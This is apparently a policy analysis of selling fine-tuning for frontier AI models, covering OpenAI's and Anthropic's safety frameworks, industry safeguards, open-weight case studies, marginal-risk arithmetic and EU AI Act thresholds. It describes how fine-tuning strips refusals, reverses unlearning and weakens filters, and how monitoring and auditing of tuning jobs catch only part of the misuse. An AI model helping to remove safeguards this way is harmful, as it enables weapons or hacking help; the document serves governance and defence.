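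OpenAI also lists enabling fine-tuning among the changes that can bring an existing model back under review, if the change makes the earlier reports on the model's abilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases, but the company's leaders can make decisions without the group. The rule is good, but its condition is loose enough that a company in a hurry to launch could decide the old reports still applied. Nothing in the framework clearly requires OpenAI to publish that decision.

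Under a footnote, models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes from a model below its High danger level ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to think their abilities have risen significantly. That is sensible when OpenAI designed the training. The footnote doesn't make clear whether it also covers models that customers fine-tune. Applying it to those would be riskier, because OpenAI would have to notice which of many thousands had gained a dangerous skill.

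OpenAI's rules may soon change. The company was rewriting its framework in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to Critical, the highest danger level for hacking, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached Critical, but still linked to the announcement of the 2025 framework. That framework doesn't specify the safeguards a Critical model needs, so customers can't tell from it whether OpenAI would let them fine-tune one.

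### What Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's 2025 policy was more demanding about tests. Testers had to do at least some basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They also had to leave a safety margin in case someone later used one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products to push the model over a danger threshold. Anthropic admitted that the size of this margin was very difficult to estimate.

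The policy's most direct statement about customers is in a footnote on safeguards. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction had to withstand red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Anthropic wrote that fine-tuning would probably make safeguards easy to remove, so passing the test might be "difficult or impossible" if untrusted users had "unmoderated fine-tuning access".

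Anthropic could still have offered fine-tuning under this rule by screening customers' training jobs or letting only trusted customers run them. The rule also covered fine-tuning sold through partners such as Amazon, because Anthropic had to document how its models met the standard on other companies' platforms.

The footnote is the best public clue to why Anthropic hasn't let customers tune its strongest models, but it is only part of the explanation. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under its less restrictive safety standard in October 2025, so this test didn't prevent the company from offering a tuning service for that model, but it still didn't offer one. Cost, low demand or a more general caution may have mattered as much as the policy.

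In version 3.4, the wording closest to customer fine-tuning concerns "unauthorized access to or modification of models", but a paying customer's tuning job would be authorised. The wording appears in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic explains that lists of specific controls had proved too rigid for future models, and that it now prefers to ask what a developer should be able to argue about a model's safety. It does not say that it changed its mind about fine-tuning.

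For a model that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that its products won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A fine-tuning service is a product, so the argument would have to cover it. In principle this could be as strict as the old footnote, but outsiders can no longer tell much from the text about how Anthropic would judge such a service.

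Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models every three to six months, and each report covers the situation up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic opened a tuning service the day after one report's cut-off date, the first report to cover it might not appear for about seven months. Releasing a significantly more capable model requires an earlier analysis, but giving customers new access to an old model does not. Anthropic would presumably review the service internally first, since its Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve relevant deployment decisions.

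### A model that was safe because it refused

An invented example shows what goes wrong when a developer opens a tuning service without a new assessment. Before release, the developer made three findings about its model:

- The released version gave little help in tests of biological weapons knowledge.
- It refused 99% of harmful requests.
- A separate filter blocked 90% of the harmful answers it did give.

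If *r* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *f* is the share of harmful answers that the filter blocks, the share of requests that get a harmful answer is

(1 − r) × (1 − f)

Suppose the original model answers 10 out of 1,000 harmful requests and the filter blocks 90% of harmful answers, so one gets through. A customer then fine-tunes the model until it refuses nothing, so *r* is zero. The model answers all 1,000 requests, and the filter lets 100 answers through. To get back to one, the filter would have to block 99.9% of harmful answers.

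This assumes the filter works equally well on the tuned model, whose answers may look different from the ones the developer tested. The original estimate was also probably too optimistic, because the model and the filter are unlikely to fail independently. A request disguised well enough to get past the model may get past the filter too.

The ability finding no longer holds either, because the developer tested a version that refused, and its low score may only have measured refusals. If the developer had tested a version without refusals, the finding would still hold after a customer removed them, and the developer would only have to worry about new skills that the customer might train in. Removing refusals would also make any tests of jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into answering, less relevant, because the customer would no longer need to trick the model.

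The developer would still have a host's usual controls. The attacker in this example triggers the filter 900 times, and an attentive host would probably suspend the account long before the thousandth request. But monitoring, which was a backup when the developer released the model, is now one of the main defences, so the developer should test how fast it works.

Under OpenAI's framework, a safety argument can rest on one or more of three claims: that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that the people with access won't misuse the model. Fine-tuning undermines the first claim, but the developer can rebuild its argument on the other two by improving its monitoring or limiting tuning to customers it trusts. OpenAI gives fine-tuning access as an example of something that can differ between users.

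In October 2024, Anthropic also described a non-binding plan to vet partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work before adjusting its safeguards for them (Anthropic, 2026). Its 2025 policy required other controls that gave equivalent assurance, such as vetting, secure access and monitoring. These provisions cover using a model with looser safeguards, but the toxicology lab that wants to fine-tune a model could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

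### Which safeguards survive

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, has published a report on the safeguards its members use or are researching. The report sets no rules, but it acknowledges most of the problems in the example, including how quickly fine-tuning can undo refusal training.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is an unreliable alternative. Developers can filter training data or try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject. The Forum warns that people may be able to reverse unlearning with fairly modest effort, and that they can restore missing information through fine-tuning or by including it in a prompt. Filtering also makes a model less useful to honest users, because the biology needed to modify a pathogen also helps in developing vaccines.

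The other safeguards the Forum lists, such as filters, identity checks and gradual release, work outside the model's weights, so a host can keep using them after the model is fine-tuned.

The Forum suggests that a model with stronger trained behaviour might need fewer access restrictions. That is reasonable when customers can only send prompts, but it is a bad trade for a fine-tuning service because customers may train the good behaviour away. A developer that relaxed its identity checks because its model reliably refused harmful requests would have to restore them before letting customers fine-tune that model.

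The Forum also describes testing safeguards both individually and together. For a tuning service, the most useful individual test would run the filters on a model that never refuses. This would measure how well the filters work alone, a figure missing from OpenAI's August comparison of its cyber models.

### When rivals offer the same abilities

A developer may want to open a tuning service because a competitor already has one, or because people can download a similar model. OpenAI's framework covers a similar case. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

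If the rival publishes open weights, OpenAI can easily meet the condition of staying more protective, because almost any hosted service has more safeguards than a model running on a user's own computer. The main constraint is then the condition about overall risk, which depends on OpenAI's own judgement about marginal risk.

Anthropic changed its position on competitors in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It may therefore justify going ahead partly by comparing its models' risks with those of other AI systems. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic relies on this comparison, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with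 competitors'. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

This argument is much weaker for fine-tuning than for training a new model. A developer that pauses training may fall behind permanently, but one that doesn't offer fine-tuning can still sell its best model, study it and build the next one. It loses only the customers who need more than prompting, and OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service suggests that it didn't expect that loss to be large.

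The companies also use different baselines to measure danger. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Meta, as METR quotes its framework, asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack.

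A fixed baseline guards against a problem OpenAI's researchers raised in connection with gpt-oss, that many small increases in danger can add up. Under Meta's wording, a model could drop below the threshold without changing if another developer released an equally dangerous one. This approach has some merit, since withholding help that is available everywhere protects nobody, but it also lets several developers each justify a release by citing the others' models.

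In its policy, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost. A competitor that showed how to audit customers' tuned models reliably would therefore put some pressure on Anthropic to audit as well, if it ever offered tuning again.

### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

The Future of Life Institute's safety index is an outside attempt to compare what companies do, and one of its indicators covers whether people can tamper with a company's safeguards. The July 2025 edition covered seven companies. The December edition, for which the institute finished gathering evidence in November, added the Chinese company Alibaba. The indicator's entries are short written findings on whether a company keeps its best model's weights private, whether any weights it has released come with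 tamper-resistant safeguards, and which models customers can tune.

By November, every company on the list except Anthropic had released the weights of at least one model. OpenAI had joined this group since July by releasing gpt-oss. The institute recorded "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for all seven of these companies.

The entries on hosted services are less informative. In July the institute noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had safety mitigations for fine-tuning. In December it repeated this for Anthropic and Google but not for OpenAI, whose customers could by then fine-tune the GPT-4.1 family instead of GPT-4o. The institute didn't explain the omission, which may be an oversight, since OpenAI's guide to fine-tuning those models describes a safety test in 13 categories.

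The institute also relied on weak evidence. For Claude 3 Haiku, it cited posts by AWS, which sold the service, and for OpenAI in July, it cited the company's launch announcement for GPT-4o fine-tuning. These sources can show that a company described some mitigations, but not how many fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests.

Companies seem to score better on the indicator if they keep their weights private and limit tuning to older or smaller models. This makes it a fair measure of how easily people can remove safeguards, but a poor measure of how much harm would follow if they did. The December entry for OpenAI lists gpt-oss as a non-frontier model but omits the company's worst-case test, which is better evidence about that harm than anything the entry includes. It would be more useful to ask each company to remove the refusals from every model it lets customers tune, and to publish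 what each model could then do and how much of that the remaining safeguards caught.

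## Customers who fine-tune open-weight models instead

Companies that want to train a strong model on their own data increasingly start from an open-weight one. If attackers can also fine-tune an open model that is as capable as a closed one, the closed model's developer prevents little harm by refusing to sell fine-tuning, and its honest customers still lose the service.

### Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research and owns the Reuters news agency, launched a model called Thomson on 24 August 2026. Its engineers started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Thomson*, a paper by Chen, Parker and colleagues, puts the final training run at under $450,000 and the whole effort at about $40 million. The run was about 1% of the total cost, and most of the money went on research, engineering and experiments that the company can use again.

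After disappointing results from simple LoRA tuning, the company changed all of Qwen's weights in several stages, a process few customers could copy. One stage used a mixture of 200 billion tokens, according to Lorica, and later ones used preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) describes senior lawyers working full-time for months on marking schemes for difficult research questions.

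The table gives some of the scores Chen and colleagues report, in per cent. GLM-5.2 is Z.AI's newer open-weight model, which Thomson Reuters tested but did not train.

| Test | Qwen3.5 | Thomson | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work, average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Tax, average | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 91.0 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | 66.2 |
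| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 |
| All tests, average | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 |

Thomson's average score across 24 tests came within a point of that of Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison. But just over half of its gain over Qwen came from two of those tests, long documents and political neutrality. GLM-5.2 did almost as well on law and tax without Thomson Reuters' training, so the company could have got much of the improvement by switching to a newer base model. It can still repeat its training on a better base model, and may then benefit from both.

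Thomson also lost some ability. Chen and colleagues report falls of 2.5 points in factuality and 6.4 points in robustness in their table, though they call coding the only area with mild forgetting.

In a blind comparison, experts preferred Thomson's answer 54% of the time and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 33% of the time. Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals could search only the open web. The comparison is a fair test of the product, but it doesn't show how much the training contributed.

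Lorica reports that, for now, Thomson handles only 5 to 10% of the workload in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, mainly reviewing large collections of contracts. CoCounsel still relies mostly on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. Joel Hron, the company's technology chief, gave cost as a main reason for building Thomson and compared using other companies' models to renting a house, which builds no equity.

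The project also shows that training unrelated to misuse can weaken safeguards. Untuned Qwen scored 95.9% in adversarial safety tests. Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London first retrained it to change its political and ethical values, and the resulting model, Snowdon, scored 78.8%. Later training produced Thomson, which scored 93.4%. Thomson Reuters had a team of lawyers testing for such problems. An insurer that stopped after the first stage might have deployed the weaker model without knowing its safeguards had declined.

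### Cursor

The coding-tool company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor chose Kimi after testing candidates on how much they knew about coding, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how well they would run in its product. Cursor then trained Kimi on a large amount of code, followed by reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks with the same tools the finished model would have.

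| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, untuned | 36.0% | 65.1% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% |

Composer 2 made a very large gain on CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses bugs in public software, it scored almost the same as the 73.0% Moonshot had reported for Kimi with Moonshot's own supporting software. Some of the training may therefore have taught the model to work well inside Cursor's product without making it much better at programming in general, though that benefit is still worth the money to Cursor.

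Composer 2 scored slightly below GPT-5.4 on both tests but cost much less to run. Its successor, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents and second on cost per task.

During Cursor's reinforcement learning, the model's average score rose, and so did the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts. This suggests that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before. A skilled attacker might get similar gains in a dangerous field, although OpenAI saw little improvement when it gave gpt-oss extra training in hacking.

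### Tinker and the market for hosted tuning

Cursor used Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under a commercial agreement, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Other hosts sell training to customers with far fewer engineers than Cursor. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* counted more than 25 start-ups working on reinforcement fine-tuning in July 2026. It also reported gains of 10 to 30 percentage points on well-defined tasks, based on examples people described to its writer. In August, River AI raised $1.1 billion to help firms train and keep their own models.

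Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, is one of the better documented services. The customer writes the training program and decides how to score the model's answers. Tinker supplies the computers, runs the model, calculates how the weights should change and stores the results. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the service started with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families and has since added more than 20, including models from Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, gpt-oss and the lab's own Inkling. They range from 4 billion to a trillion weights, and Tinker offered several of them on their release day. Customers may therefore have a shorter wait to tune a new open-weight model than a new Gemini model.

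Thinking Machines Lab says that its first users were researchers and that larger companies followed. It says some of those companies trained models that beat the best general models at the companies' own tasks. It does not say how many customers it has, so it is hard to tell how far the business has grown.

It is also unclear how Tinker screens its users. The company invites people to sign up online, and the security features it describes are encryption, single sign-on and logs for customers' administrators. These protect customers' data but don't prevent misuse. Tinker could look for jobs that remove a model's refusals, because training text has to pass through its servers. But customers can score the model's outputs on their own computers, so Tinker may have less evidence of what the training is for.

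Services like Tinker weaken one of the remaining barriers to misuse. Tse and colleagues argue that well-resourced attackers pose most of the risk from the largest open-weight models, because running and tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Tinker rents out the computing power and publishes recipes that supply some of the expertise. But an attacker who uses it has to go through a company that could notice the misuse.

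### The marginal-risk argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, assess the marginal risk of open models by comparing them with closed models and older technology, such as web search. They were writing about the release of weights, but a closed developer can ask the same question about selling fine-tuning. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. For a closed developer worried about criminals who want to attack hospital networks, they would look like this:

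1. State the threat, including who the criminals are and what they want the model to do.
2. Work out what they can already do without the service, including with open-weight models.
3. Work out how well existing defences, such as software updates and network monitoring, protect hospitals.
4. Measure how much more the criminals could do with a tuned version of the closed model.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend hospitals against the extra danger.
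6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Criminals can already do a lot with open models. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received them. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, cites public reports that someone used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks this autumn.

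The case for selling fine-tuning starts with the fact that someone who wants harmful help can remove the refusals from a capable open-weight model instead. The House committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Z.AI's latest open-weight model takes a few thousand dollars of computing. If that model is as capable as a closed developer's, the developer's refusal to sell fine-tuning prevents harm only by people who would have used its service and won't use the open model.

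When a developer refuses to let customers fine-tune its most capable models, honest customers who need the service lose out. The software company C3 AI, for example, needed it because its programming system does not appear in public training data. Lorica reports that retrieval alone gave an 11% pass rate on C3's coding tests. With agents and tools, the best general models reached about 60%, but each answer took around two minutes. C3 then trained its own model from open weights, which a company with fewer specialists might not have managed.

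Kapoor and colleagues do not argue that closed developers should sell fine-tuning, and their framework supports that conclusion only if someone measures the marginal risk. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including hacking, biological weapons and scams, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Two years later, closed developers still have not published a comparison of their own fine-tuned models with fine-tuned open ones, the evidence that the framework's fourth step requires.

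### How far open models trail

The argument depends on open and closed models being about equally capable, but on average they aren't. In Epoch AI's measurement of October 2025, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months, or about 7 points on its index of general ability. Epoch AI later found that the gap since January 2026 averaged four months, or 8 points, which it compared to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

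A second index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives a similar result. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal website that tracks the index, listed GLM-5.2 at 51 points on 17 June and Claude Fable 5 at 60. GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

The delay seems longer for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute found in August that the best open models were four to seven months behind, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months.

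The House committee disagrees, concluding that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as hacking. Its main evidence is that an American developer found Z.AI's newest model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. That gap is only a month shorter than the one the committee rejects. It is more worrying that anyone can now freely download a model comparable, for this kind of work, to one that was once restricted to a few dozen organisations.

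Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number hides which abilities open models have caught up in. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, for example, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on coding by 66.8% to 57.4% but lost on general agent tasks by 61.0% to 83.4%. A developer therefore has to compare models on the specific danger it is worried about. There is much less evidence for biology than for hacking, although SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind in both.

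These figures suggest that the argument works for closed models that were at the frontier more than about seven months ago, such as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Open models have probably overtaken GPT-5 in most respects, so misuse is now a poor reason for Microsoft to let only invited customers fine-tune it. The argument does not work for the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### An illustration with invented numbers

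Let *p(open)* be the chance that an attacker succeeds with a tuned open-weight model, and *p(closed)* the chance with a tuned closed model. If the closed developer sells no fine-tuning, a share *s* of attackers use the open model and the rest give up. If it does sell fine-tuning, all of them try the hosted service first. The host stops a share *d* of them, and a share *s* of those it stops then turn to the open model. Selling fine-tuning raises an attacker's average chance of success by

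(1 − d) × (p(closed) − s × p(open))

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the open model gives a 2% chance of success and the host stops half of all attackers. Skilled attackers nearly always switch to the open model if they have to, so *s* is 90%. Unskilled ones usually give up, so *s* is 30%.

| Closed model | Chance of success with it | Attackers | Extra successes per 1,000 attackers |
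|---|---|---|---|
| At the open-weight level | 2% | Skilled | 1 |
| At the open-weight level | 2% | Unskilled | 7 |
| Well above it | 10% | Skilled | 41 |
| Well above it | 10% | Unskilled | 47 |

If attackers are skilled and the closed model is only as capable as open-weight models, the service adds one success to the 18 that would have happened anyway. A developer could reasonably accept that in return for serving thousands of honest customers. With the stronger model, the service adds 41. The host would have to stop 98.8% of attackers to reduce that to one, but the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested caught only 56.2% of harmful jobs.

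The formula counts successful attacks but doesn't account for how serious each one is. A stronger model might also allow more serious attacks, which would widen the difference between the two models.

### When the baseline keeps moving

Fine-tuning services could make it easier for developers to cite each other's releases to justify their own. Z.AI helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which weighs the benefits of releasing weights against the marginal risk. If closed developers already sell fine-tuning of a similar model, Z.AI can argue that its next release adds little risk. A closed developer can then cite Z.AI's release when it offers fine-tuning of a slightly stronger model.

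Without a fixed baseline or a similar limit, the marginal-risk argument would eventually justify tuning any model, because open developers have so far caught up within months. By that reasoning, Anthropic could now offer self-serve tuning of Mythos Preview for hacking. That would be a strange result, even if GLM-5.3 has made the original restriction less useful.

The convenience of a closed service also weakens the argument that attackers could fine-tune open-weight models instead. In the illustration, the same model produces seven extra successes among unskilled attackers and one among skilled attackers, only because fewer of the unskilled would bother with open weights. *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that even companies find open models demanding to run. A closed service with a simple upload page could therefore attract people who would never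 have rented a server.

Fine-tuning a developer's closed model is more convenient for attackers than fine-tuning an open one, but this advantage shrinks each year. Tinker and its competitors make open models easier to tune, and other people publish versions with the refusals already removed, so an unskilled attacker may not need to train anything. The advantage is probably small now for text that helps with fraud or harassment, but it could still be significant for long hacking operations, which need a large model and someone able to run it.

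### Records, and where refused customers go

A developer that sells fine-tuning for a closed model can record who trained what and close accounts. If attackers use that service instead of a private copy of an open model, police can ask the developer for its records. Careful attackers will avoid the service for that reason, so these controls help mainly against careless ones.

Open models can have oversight if they run on someone else's servers. Kapoor and colleagues note that specialised hosts know which models their customers are using and could work with developers to monitor them. A closed developer should therefore compare its service with hosts such as Tinker and Fireworks, as well as with an open model that a customer runs privately. If those hosts screened their customers well, customers who turned to them after the developer refused them would still be under some supervision.

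Refusing to sell tuning may push honest customers towards models that nobody oversees. If the insurer accidentally weakened the refusals of a model it had downloaded, no provider would test the result. The framework that Kapoor and colleagues propose covers only deliberate misuse, so it leaves out accidents like this one. For accidents, a closed service that tests every tuned model could well be safer than no service at all.

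Larger customers are less likely to come back. Thomson Reuters wanted to own its model, which a hosted version of Claude would not have allowed. Forlini describes companies that turned to open models because they feared exposing their trade secrets, especially after Anthropic began keeping chats with its strongest models for 30 days. Hosted tuning would require these companies to upload even more of their data. Harvey once had OpenAI train a model for it, but built its latest legal model, Tenet, on Kimi K3.

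American companies may also come under pressure to stop using the strongest open models, most of which are Chinese. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, which had used Chinese models for work such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees warned that companies could come to depend on models that are hard to trace and replace. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor's developer told them it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. It has an alternative that most companies lack, because its new owner, SpaceX, makes the Grok models. Grok 4.5 was the first that the two companies trained together, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon,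 2026).

Criminals will ignore the pressure to give up Chinese models. If honest American companies give them up, closed developers that withhold tuning will hurt their customers more without preventing any more harm. The House committee found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. Eleven days later, Amazon released Ergo, which American companies can download and tune. Amazon claims that Ergo beats GPT-5.5 at software engineering, but GPT-5.5 was already seven months old, so companies that need to tune something closer to the frontier still have few American options.

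## What European and American rules say about fine-tuned models

Thomson Reuters became a downstream modifier when it retrained Alibaba's Qwen model, and the first stage of its training weakened the model's safeguards. Lawmakers have to decide whether a downstream modifier takes on any of the original developer's duties. In the EU, this depends mainly on how much computing power the new training used, and American state laws also rely on computing thresholds. Very few customers use enough to reach these thresholds, so usually either the original developer remains responsible for the fine-tuned model or nobody is responsible for it.

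### The one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on "providers", the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and put them on the European market. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the company that did the tuning becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this question.

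In principle, a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission (2025) offers training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as an "indicative criterion". A modifier normally becomes a provider if

C(modification) > C(original) / 3

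Some customers can't find out or estimate how much compute the original training took. If the original model has systemic risk, they use a third of 10^25 operations instead, because the Act presumes that models trained with more than that are among the most capable. For other models they use a third of 10^23, the Commission's rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose.

The threshold still applies. The European Commission repeats it in the FAQ of its AI Act help service, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July 2026 amendments, lists no change to how the Act treats modified models. However, the Commission warns that its approach may change as customers use more compute.

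### How far customers are from the line

A common estimate of the compute in a training job is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 letters of 500 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 15 million tokens. Developers of closed models rarely publish their models' size, so the table uses an assumed size of a trillion weights for the first three jobs. The last column compares each job with a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

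| Training job | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's letters | 1 trillion | 15 million | 9 × 10^19 | 0.003% |
| Toxicology lab's data | 1 trillion | 50 million | 3 × 10^20 | 0.009% |
| Large coding project | 1 trillion | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.4% |
| One stage of Thomson | 397 billion | 200 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 14% |

The figure for Thomson may be much too high, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Reinforcement fine-tuning takes more compute because the model also generates the answers it trains on, but the insurer would still be far below the threshold even if it used a hundred times as much.

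A customer would have to train the trillion-weight model on about 560 billion tokens to cross the threshold. That would cost roughly $14 million at the $25 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for fine-tuning GPT-4o.

For an open-weight model, the comparison depends only on the number of tokens, because the original training and the customer's training involve the same number of weights and 6 × *N* cancels out. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the customer would need more than 5 trillion. Thomson Reuters' 200 billion would count only if Alibaba had trained Qwen on fewer than 600 billion, which is very unlikely for a model of that size. A company like Cursor, which trained Kimi heavily on code and then with reinforcement learning, could come much closer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

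The threshold is also, oddly, much stricter for customers who cannot estimate the original model's training compute. If Thomson Reuters could not estimate Qwen's, and Qwen did not count as having systemic risk, the limit would be a third of 10^23 FLOP. By the rough estimate above, one stage of Thomson Reuters's training used 14 times that much. A developer can spare its customers this stricter limit by publishing its model's size and number of training tokens, which lets them estimate the compute.

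A customer could use 3 × 10^25 operations to modify a model that took 10^26 to train without passing the threshold of one-third of the original training compute. Someone who used the same amount to train a new model would have to notify the Commission, because the Act would presume that the model was among the most capable. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model. This treats customers of large and small models equally, but it also allows more compute for modifying larger models, which are often more dangerous.

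### On either side of the line

A customer that crosses the threshold has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The customer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. An AI company could do this, but an insurer with thirty codes could not, which is a good reason to set the threshold high.

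A customer below the threshold has no duties as a model provider, but it may still have duties for the product it builds, for example if it uses the model to choose between job applicants. Under the July amendments, those duties apply from 2 December 2027. They concern the product's intended use, so they would do little about a recruitment model that also no longer refused to help with weapons.

### Who modifies a hosted model

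The threshold applies only if the customer is the one modifying the model. That is less clear with hosted fine-tuning, because the customer chooses the data while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission says in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor when a customer tunes a model through a provider's API, and that each case needs its own assessment.

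If the Commission decided that the provider was the one modifying the model, the one-third threshold would not matter. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's duties would also cover the tuned versions.

Microsoft's service for GPT-5 is even harder to classify because OpenAI made the model, Microsoft runs the training and the customer supplies the data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says it is not always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply, and recommends addressing the uncertainty in contracts. The Commission can consider a contract when deciding who is in charge of training a model, but the contract alone doesn't settle the matter.

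### What the original provider must cover

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. A provider that doesn't follow it must show in some other adequate way that it complies.

The code requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks, including "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking", taking into account how the developer releases the model. A developer that sells only prompt access can therefore worry less about fine-tuning than one that sells self-serve tuning. Suitable safeguards include filters and limiting access to vetted users, so a developer could let customers train away the model's refusals if it can show that its other protections are strong enough.

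Signatories must compare the risks the model poses with safeguards in place to those it poses when "fully elicited", meaning testers have brought out everything it can do. Testing only a version that refuses dangerous requests would not meet this requirement. Signatories must also leave a safety margin in case their tests missed something or someone gets around the safeguards. The code's main text doesn't clearly require a worst-case test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, in which researchers also trained the model to be better at dangerous work.

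Opening a fine-tuning service for an existing model would probably require a new assessment. Before release, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that explanation. It must update the report if the model's abilities or the ways it can act change materially, for instance through further training. If the signatory deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market. A company could argue that a tuning service changes who can train the model and not the model itself, but this argument would be weak if its original explanation relied on trained refusals.

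This is stricter than the similar provision in OpenAI's voluntary framework, because a regulator can check compliance. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and signatories need to publish a summary only if it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, so customers and researchers may never learn how a developer justified its tuning service.

The code gives some outsiders another way to study a model without its safeguards. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already met the code's standards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. This access would help people measuring dangerous abilities, but not people studying emergent misalignment, who need to fine-tune the model themselves.

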